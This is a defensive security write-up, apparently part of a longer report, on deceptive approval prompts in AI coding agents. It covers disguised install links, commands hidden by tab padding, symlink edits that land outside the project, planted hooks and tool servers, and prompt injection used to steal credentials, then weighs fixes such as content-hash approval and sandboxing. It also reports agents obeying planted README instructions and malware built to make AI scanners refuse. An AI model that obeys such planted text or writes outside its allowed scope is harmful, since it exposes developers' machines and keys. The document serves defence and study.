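The trust prompts in TrustFall left out what would run. In other flaws, the prompt described a different action from the one that followed. A user could read such a prompt carefully, approve what it showed, and still run a stranger's command or change a file outside the project.

### A configuration entry inside a link

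Cursor lets websites offer a tool server through an install link, which saves users from editing `mcp.json` by hand. When someone installs Cursor, it registers itself with the operating system as the program that opens links beginning with `cursor://`. This install link contains a harmless entry:

```text
cursor://anysphere.cursor-deeplink/mcp/install?name=example&config=eyJjb21tYW5kIjoidG91Y2giLCJhcmdzIjpbIi90bXAvbGluay13YXMtb3BlbmVkIl19
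```

`name` is the server's label. `config` holds the configuration entry in base64, a way of writing any data with letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 isn't encryption, so anyone can decode it, but hardly anyone can read it at sight. Here it decodes to:

```json
{"command":"touch","args":["/tmp/link-was-opened"]}
```

Proofpoint's *CursorJack* (2026) describes what happens next:

1. The user clicks the link, and the browser asks whether to open Cursor.
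2. Cursor shows a window with the server's name and command, and warns that the server will run commands with the user's privileges.
3. The user clicks "Install".
4. Cursor adds the entry to `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, the user-scope file.
5. Cursor runs the command, and runs it again every time the user starts the editor.

Whoever writes the link chooses both the name and the command, so the window in step 2 is the user's only practical chance to find out what they are installing.

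### How the install window hid the command

The approval window was unreliable from early on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025) describes a medium-severity flaw in which the window showed the command but not its arguments. For a server that starts with `python` or `sh`, the user would see only the name of a familiar interpreter, not what it would run.

Cursor added the arguments to the window, but the security company Cyata then found a way to bypass the normal warning. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025), a crafted link could make Cursor present the installation as Playwright, a browser automation tool, while a different command ran. The flaw, CVE-2025-64106, has a severity score of 8.8. NVD's *CVE-2025-64106 Detail* lists versions 1.7.28 and below as affected.

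The title of OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) describes this as a "Speedbump Modal Bypass". A speed bump is a window designed to make the user stop and think. The name suggests that Cursor showed a more reassuring window for some installations, and that a link could open that window for an arbitrary command.

Cursor patched the flaw within two days of its discovery. The public accounts don't describe the code change, but NVD attributes the flaw to poor input validation, so Cursor presumably began checking the link more strictly before choosing what to show. The safest design is to build the window from the decoded entry that Cursor will save, so that a well-known product name can't replace the command. Cursor published the CVE record on 4 November 2025, which gave users more than six weeks to update before Cyata published its account on 19 December, much longer than for CurXecute or MCPoison.

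In January 2026, Proofpoint tested install links again. The approval window now showed the real command, but a link could use any name, such as "Azure DevOps", and Cursor didn't check who had made the link. Cursor showed the same warning for links from its directory and from a phishing page. Outlook didn't make `cursor://` links clickable, so the researchers emailed an ordinary web link to a page that redirected to the install link.

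Cursor closed the report as out of scope. That is defensible if the only question is the window's accuracy, because Cursor displayed the command correctly and it was the sender who deceived the user. Proofpoint also found no way to run a command unless the user clicked and accepted. But it warned that an attacker could use a very long command to push the dangerous arguments out of the preview.

Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (15 July 2026) reports that Cursor's approval window for install links displayed a command's arguments in a single-line text field. Suppose an argument starts with `echo ready`, continues with a long run of tab characters and ends with a `touch` command. The user sees only `echo ready`, because the rest is beyond the right edge of the field, but Cursor runs all of it.

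Adversa AI also put an install link inside a link for reviewing a pull request. Cursor checked only the outer link and later acted on the inner one. The install window still appeared, this time for a server named "GitHub", but the user had clicked expecting to review code, so that name would not have seemed out of place.

Cursor closed both reports as duplicates. In its reply about the hidden arguments, it said that the root cause was the single-line field and that the original report dated from 27 April 2026. Cursor evidently accepts that the window has to show the command, but version 3.9.8, the latest on the day Adversa AI published, still had the fault. It seems simple to fix, either by wrapping the text over several lines or by making tabs visible.

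Like Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf could install tool servers from a link, according to Adversa AI's survey. Links for Claude Code and Codex only fill in a message, which the user then has to send. This design is safer, but until version 2.1.118, a flaw in how Claude Code handled a link's contents let a link run a command silently.

### A file name that leads somewhere else

File edits can mislead the user in a similar way. A symbolic link is a special file that contains the path of another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the operating system normally opens the other file instead. These two commands show the effect:

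```sh
ln -s ~/notes.txt project_settings.json
echo "hello" > project_settings.json
```

The first command creates a symbolic link in the current folder. The second appears to write to `project_settings.json`, but the text ends up in `notes.txt` in the home directory. Git can store symbolic links, and cloning a repository recreates them on macOS and Linux. Windows restricts who can create them.

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, describes how a repository can use such a link against six coding agents:

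1. The repository contains a link named `project_settings.json` that points to a file in the home directory. Its README asks for a certain line in `project_settings.json`.
2. A developer clones the repository and asks the agent to set up the project.
3. The model follows the README and requests the edit.
4. The client asks the developer to approve an edit to `project_settings.json`.
5. The developer approves, and the operating system writes the line to the file in the home directory.

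If the link points to the shell's startup file, the line can run as a command when the developer next opens a terminal. Wiz also added a login key to the developer's SSH settings, but an attacker could use it only if the computer accepts incoming SSH connections, which many laptops don't. If the link points to the user's tool configuration file, the agent could register a server while the prompt shows an unrelated file.

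The attack works because the client follows a symbolic link and writes outside the project, while the approval window shows the link's name instead of the real destination. If the window showed the real destination, the developer would have a reason to refuse.

In one test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning included the statement "this is a symbolic link to the Claude settings file". The approval prompt left out the link, which the user needed to know about, and showed only an edit to `project_settings.json`.

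### How the six vendors responded

Only Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed the user a misleading file name before writing to the file. The other three products either wrote to the file before requesting approval or never requested it.

| Product | What happened in the test | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asked about the link's name | Report rejected, but newer versions show a warning |
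| Cursor | Showed the link's name, wrote after "Accept" | Fixed in 3.0 |
| Antigravity | Asked about the link's name | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote first, then offered "Undo" | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | Wrote first, then offered "Accept" and "Reject" | Acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Augment | Wrote without asking | Acknowledged, no fix announced |

Amazon Q and Windsurf finished writing the file before the buttons appeared, so showing the correct path in the window would not have protected users. CurXecute had exploited the same order of events in Cursor a year earlier.

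SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, so Wiz was judging its parent company's response as well as competitors' responses. Google and AWS each took roughly twelve weeks to release a fix, so the dates don't suggest favourable treatment. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence of real attacks.

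AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers the symbolic link flaw and a second flaw, in which Amazon Q automatically ran commands from a project's configuration files after the user had trusted the workspace. AWS gave the second flaw a CVE number and fixed it, whereas Anthropic had called much the same behaviour intended when Adversa AI reported TrustFall.

Cursor's CVE record is harder to match to the Wiz report. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* covers only the path-checking flaw that let Cursor write without approval, which an attacker could trigger by pointing a link to a file that didn't exist yet. In the Wiz test, the user accepted a proposed edit, but Cursor's edit window had shown the wrong file, which the NVD record doesn't mention. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws*, the same CVE number also belongs to a finding by Cato Networks, so Cursor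 seems to have handled two reports under one number.

### Anthropic's argument about consent

Wiz reported the problem to Anthropic on 14 February 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as "informative" the next day. It considered the case outside its threat model because the user had chosen to trust the folder and then to approve the edit.

Even if trust in a folder covers everything in it, the first decision can't justify much here, because the file that changed was outside the folder. The second decision concerned a file name that Claude Code had displayed, but Claude Code then changed a different file. Wiz makes the same objection and says that consent requires accurate information, though it leaves open whether a tool or its user should be responsible for recognising a deceptive project.

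Anthropic treats some writes through symbolic links as flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* describes a case in which a command in Claude Code's sandbox created a link and Claude Code then wrote through it without asking the user. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.64. The main difference from cases where the prompt showed the wrong file name is that the user saw no prompt. If that difference decides what counts as a flaw, a write approved under the wrong file name would not count as one, even though the prompt did not protect the user.

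Wiz found that Claude Code now resolves links and warns before writing to sensitive files, starting with version 2.1.173. The day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that it had already added a warning to the edit prompt in version 2.1.32 after an internal review. It dated that change to 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the issue. Yet Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The first warning may have missed some cases, but neither company explains the discrepancy.

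Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) reports the same deception with a shell command in six command-line agents, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI. The user approves copying what looks like a video into a documentation folder, but the destination is a link to a tool configuration file, so the copy adds a server that starts at the next launch. OpenAI and Google declined the report because the user had approved the copy. Google had released its fix for Antigravity's misleading edit prompt days before Adversa AI published.

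### What an approval prompt must show

An approval prompt can work as a control only if it appears before the action and shows what the action will do. For a file edit, the prompt must show the resolved path, which is the path after the client has followed every link. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend resolving a path before checking whether it is inside the permitted folder. In their example, `/repo/exports/latest` appears to be in the project but resolves to `/private/payroll`, so the check rejects it.

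The client has to compare the resolved path with its list of protected files as well as check the folder, because the dangerous file may also be in the project. SymJack's fake video could point to the project's own `.mcp.json`, which would pass the test in the slides. Copilot CLI warned about links that led outside the project, though it showed the link's own name, and gave no warning about links to files inside the project.

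The approval question itself also has to show the resolved path. Adversa AI found that Claude Code 2.1.129 warned about a sensitive file when a copy would overwrite `.mcp.json`, but still displayed the symbolic link's path. When a copy would overwrite a private SSH key, the only hint was in the option to always allow access to the `.ssh` folder, which a user choosing the plain "Yes" could easily miss.

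A prompt to approve a command must show the program and all of its arguments, with nothing cut off or out of view. Anthropic adopted a strict version of this rule for part of Claude Code on 30 October 2026. Users can review and approve recently blocked calls, but Claude Code now rejects the approval if they can't read the whole call, even if only because the terminal window is too short. According to its permissions guide, Anthropic also offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. Cursor could apply the same rule to install links by disabling the "Install" button until the full command is visible.

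Even a complete command may not tell the user what the code it runs will do. Many genuine servers start with `npx` and the name of a package, which `npx` downloads and runs. Proofpoint therefore recommends that publishers sign their servers and that clients verify the signatures, much as app stores do. A signature would show who made a server, but the user would still have to decide whether to trust that publisher.

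Shell commands are the hardest to describe accurately, because the client has to work out from the text which files a command will change. Until 9 November 2026, Claude Code checked the paths in `cp` and `mv` commands less thoroughly when the command itself was written with a full path, such as `/bin/cp`. Anthropic warns that its rules for shell commands match only the text and are not a security boundary around a program. A prompt based on that text cannot list every file a script will change, so file writes by shell commands still need the operating-system limits that NVIDIA recommends.

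## What the fixes check and what they leave open

A planted command can do harm only after someone writes its entry in the configuration file, the client loads that entry, and a program starts with the user's permissions. Each fix acts at one of these stages. The table shows what the client does under each fix when something goes wrong.

| Remedy | Agent adds an entry | Repository supplies an entry | Approved entry changes | Code behind the entry changes | Main cost |
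|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the agent writes | Asks | Nothing | Asks if the agent makes the change | Nothing | A prompt for each configuration edit |
| Approval tied to content | Asks before starting it | Asks before starting it | Asks again | Asks only if it also checks the code | A prompt after each change |
| Executable settings barred from project files | Ignores barred settings | Ignores barred settings | Ignores barred settings | Nothing | Each developer has to choose these settings |
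| Separate prompt for each server, with refusal as the default | Asks | Asks | Nothing | Nothing | A prompt for each new server |
| Organisation-managed settings | Blocks unlisted servers | Blocks unlisted servers | Blocks it if the rule covers the command | Nothing | Developers wait for an administrator |
| Isolation of the server process | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Setup work, and some servers stop working |

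### Where each remedy acts

Cursor fixed CurXecute by requiring approval before the agent writes to a configuration file. This rarely interrupts users, because agents seldom need to change those files, but it doesn't cover files that arrive through the repository. It also depends on the client detecting every write and showing the real destination. In automated builds there may be nobody to ask, and Adversa AI notes that agents there often run in modes that approve actions automatically. The security company Anzenna wants users to confirm new hooks "out of band", through a channel the agent can't influence. Copilot's prompt once fell short of that standard because the agent could switch it off by editing a settings file.

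A check just before the server starts, such as the separate prompt that Adversa AI recommends, covers both routes because it applies no matter who wrote the entry. If the prompt defaults to refusal, the server stays off when a developer presses Enter out of habit, and it can also stay off in a build job where no one is there to answer. The prompt doesn't protect against later changes to the entry if the client ties approval only to the server's name, which was the fault in MCPoison.

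Barring a setting from project files means developers don't have to decide whether to trust it there. This works well for settings that only grant approval, such as those in TrustFall, since developers who want them can put them in their own user-scope settings. The agent must not be able to edit those settings freely, or an attacker will target them instead, as in Amp. Barring server entries too would stop attackers from adding tool servers through a repository, but teams could no longer share entries that way.

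An organisation can use managed settings to decide which hooks and servers to allow for all its developers. According to *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026), Claude Code's `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting blocks hooks from users, projects and plugins, leaving only those the company has vetted. It therefore also blocks a hook that malware adds to a developer's personal settings. But someone has to examine each hook and server before allowing it, and developers without an employer's IT department have to do this themselves.

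Isolation is the only one of the six fixes that still helps after a wrong decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. This is a particular problem for tool servers, whose purpose is to reach things outside the project. A server for a production database needs the password and a network connection, and a malicious version can misuse both even when the sandbox works as intended. Sandboxes can also fail when programs outside them read what the agent produces inside, as Fadilpašić (2026) points out in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*.

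### Approving an entry by its content

Suppose a project's `.mcp.json` defines a server called `notes`, which runs `python3 tools/notes_server.py`. Approval tied to content, adapted here from a proposal by Mindgard, would work like this:

1. The developer reads the entry and approves it.
2. The client puts the entry into a standard form and calculates its SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the text does.
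3. It saves the hash and a copy of the entry outside the project, where neither a contributor nor the agent can change them.
4. A colleague commits a different command under the same name, and the developer pulls the change.
5. At the next start, the client calculates the hash again, finds that it differs, and leaves the server off.
6. It shows the developer the old and new commands and asks again.
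7. If the developer accepts, the client saves the new hash. Otherwise the server stays off.

With the `jq` utility installed, this command does the work of step 2:

```sh
jq -cS '.mcpServers.notes' .mcp.json | shasum -a 256
```

`jq` sorts the fields and removes optional spaces, so this check, unlike Cursor's patch for MCPoison, doesn't ask again when a formatting tool rearranges the file. In step 6 the developer might see this:

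```diff
- python3 tools/notes_server.py
+ touch /tmp/entry-changed
```

The hash has to cover the whole entry, including its environment variables, because a changed search path can make `python3` run a different program. Mindgard also proposes showing which files were added or deleted and the name of the person who committed the change. The name is weak evidence because it can be forged. Fogel describes malware that chose a false commit author to suit each repository, such as GitHub's own automation. A familiar name in the prompt could reassure a developer who is deciding whether to approve a malicious change, so the client should show a name only if it has verified the commit's signature.

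### When the entry stays the same

If the colleague edits `tools/notes_server.py` but leaves `.mcp.json` alone, the entry's hash stays the same, so the client starts the new code without prompting the user. Mindgard's proposal deals with this by also hashing the files the configuration refers to.

A script usually depends on other files, however. Python looks for modules in the script's own folder first, so a new file beside `notes_server.py` can change what the script does without changing the script. To catch this, the client would have to hash the entire folder, and a team still developing its server would then get a prompt after almost every update. Such a team might do better to release its server as a versioned package and have the project use a fixed version.

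A configuration entry that runs `npx example-server` doesn't specify a version, so the code it runs can change whenever the publisher releases an update. `npx example-server@1.4.2` fixes the version of that package, but the package may accept a range of versions for the libraries it uses. To fix those as well, the team needs a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every library.

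Plugins can bundle hooks, scripts and tool servers, which makes the chain of calls longer. Red Hat (2026) warns that a plugin's skill can call a command, which calls a script, which reaches a tool server, when the user has agreed only to install the plugin. Red Hat also found that plugin updates use no version pinning or content hash, so users get whatever is in the plugin's main branch at that moment.

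Some plugin marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed Git commit, but a pin is useful only if the client checks what it received. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never verified that the files they received matched it. The client has to hash the code it is about to run after any download has finished.

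### Whether people read the prompts

Half of the remedies in the table depend on someone reading a prompt. The most detailed figures on how users respond to prompts come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. It reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without reading, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

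In a controlled experiment, an outside research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers on their own machines. Those developers may well be more careful, but they would have to be far more careful before anyone could rely on the prompt.

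The drop from 17% to 5% supports OpenAI's worry about approval fatigue. But even testers who had seen few prompts approved the dangerous command about five times out of six, which weakens Mindgard's argument that prompts about configuration would be rare enough for people to notice. Rarity helps, but the prompt also has to make the danger easy to see, for instance by showing the old and new commands together. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything automatically, although many of those rejections probably have more to do with the proposed approach than with safety.

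Many users also choose to see fewer approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used `bypassPermissions` or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals bypassed. Developers whose clients rely on approval prompts for security have to expect this.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those it considers dangerous. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. In the same experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks designed to get past it. After Anthropic made improvements, auto mode still missed 7% of the attacks.

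Auto mode could stop a manipulated agent from adding a server entry. It probably does nothing about an entry that arrives with the repository, because starting the server involves no tool call for the classifier to review. The same is true of hooks. Auto mode therefore doesn't replace a startup prompt for configuration that arrives with the repository.

### What the MCP guidance requires

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists a malicious startup command in a client's configuration as a threat. A client that offers one-click setup of local servers must first show the exact command with all its arguments, identify it as potentially dangerous, require explicit approval, and let the user cancel. Cursor's single-line field for install links does not fully meet these requirements. *Security Best Practices* only recommends other measures, including warnings about risky commands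 and a sandbox that gives the server minimal rights.

These requirements follow Delimarsky's proposal in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (2025). The proposal covers only new installations, not changes to existing entries, so a client could comply fully and still run a swapped command, as Cursor did in MCPoison. It is also debatable whether the proposal applies to an entry in a cloned repository, since the user hasn't clicked to install anything. Delimarsky accepts that some users will approve malicious commands despite the warning and recommends further protections such as sandboxes and signatures.

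The protocol's latest revision, in July 2026, was its largest since launch, but the main changes announced don't close this gap. They concern remote servers, extensions, authorization and the retirement of old features (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A rule requiring approval before any local server first starts, and again whenever its entry changes, would cover both routes.

### Use in real attacks

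Attackers have used agent configuration in real campaigns since at least February 2026. That month, malicious npm packages registered a hostile tool server in Cursor and other coding agents, according to Raj's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that the server used prompt injection to obtain SSH keys and cloud credentials. In June the Hades worm used stolen GitHub tokens to commit hooks and startup tasks to every repository its victims could change, and Fogel reports that it reached 73 Microsoft repositories. Its predecessor, Miasma, had used seven kinds of configuration file to launch one program, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes related malware that adds session-start hooks to the agent settings in a developer's home directory. In August someone took over the GitHub account behind the npm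 package keyv and spread another such worm, according to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026). Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that in October a file planted in a customer's Downloads folder contained instructions for a coding agent. David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) notes that Forever Security stopped the agent before any malicious code ran, and that the successful attacks on Codex and Claude Code were Forever Security's own tests. CurXecute, MCPoison, TrustFall and GhostApproval were also demonstrations by researchers.

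The hooks in these campaigns were features working as designed, so patches for the published flaws would not have stopped them. Fogel's counts don't separate victims who opened an infected repository from those who installed an infected package, which makes it hard to tell how much the hooks added to the spread.

Content-tied approval would have warned developers about Hades, because the worm added new hooks to repositories they already trusted. It is much weaker against the malware Tenable describes, because that malware already runs with the user's rights and so can probably rewrite the client's saved approvals along with the settings. Managed settings protect better against this malware if changing them requires an administrator's password.

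### Checks for developers

Cloning a repository doesn't run its hooks or servers, so a developer can inspect a fresh clone in a plain terminal before opening it in an editor or agent:

```sh
git grep -nE 'command|SessionStart|folderOpen|enable(AllProject|dMcpjson)' \
  -- .mcp.json .claude .cursor .vscode .gemini .codex
```

This lists most of the lines that start or approve a program. Adversa AI advises also checking the arguments for options such as `-e` and `--eval`, which carry inline code. An empty result doesn't prove the repository is safe, since a rule file can contain an instruction in ordinary prose for the model to run something, as one of the files in the Hades campaign did. If the project arrives as an archive, GitSpawn is a reason to clone the folder first.

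The user-scope files are worth the same check from time to time. Anzenna suggests searching the home directory for every Claude settings file, and the Gemini CLI and Cursor files are worth including. A session-start hook that the developer doesn't remember adding is a strong warning sign. After the October case, David advised developers never to start an agent in the Downloads folder or any other folder they don't control.

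If such a hook suggests that a machine may be infected, the safer order is to disconnect it from the network, remove the `gh-token-monitor` background service, and then revoke the GitHub token. Fogel warns that Hades installs this service, which deletes the home directory if the stolen token stops working. Following Tenable's recommendation to replace GitHub tokens immediately after installing an untrusted package could therefore trigger the deletion.

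### Checks for build systems

A build job can't ask anyone, so the team has to make the decisions in advance. Besides a mandatory review of any change to agent configuration, Tenable recommends storing the expected hashes of these files and comparing them before an agent starts. On a Linux build machine, one command can do the comparison:

```sh
sha256sum --check --strict /etc/agent-config.sha256
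```

The list of hashes must be stored outside the branch under test, or a pull request could change both a file and its hash. The command checks only the files on the list, so if a project has never had a `.mcp.json`, a pull request that adds one will pass, much as new dotfiles did in Cursor. The job needs a second test that fails if it finds any agent configuration file that isn't on the list.

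Some further measures reduce what an attacker can reach:

- Install packages with `npm install --ignore-scripts`, which blocks the installation scripts that started the infection in the campaign Tenable studied. Some packages need their scripts to work, and the team will have to run those separately.
- Start Claude Code with `--strict-mcp-config`, naming only the servers the job needs.
- Keep deployment keys and publishing tokens out of any job in which an agent reads a stranger's code.
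- Send a file for another kind of analysis if an AI scanner refuses to read it. Tenable found malware that opened with requests for weapons instructions, apparently so that a scanner's safety training would make it refuse.

Security teams can also watch for servers that start anyway. Adversa AI suggests looking for a long-running process started by Claude Code whose command matches an entry in the `.mcp.json` of a recently cloned third-party project. This is narrower than an alert every time an agent launches `python` or `node`, which would go off constantly.
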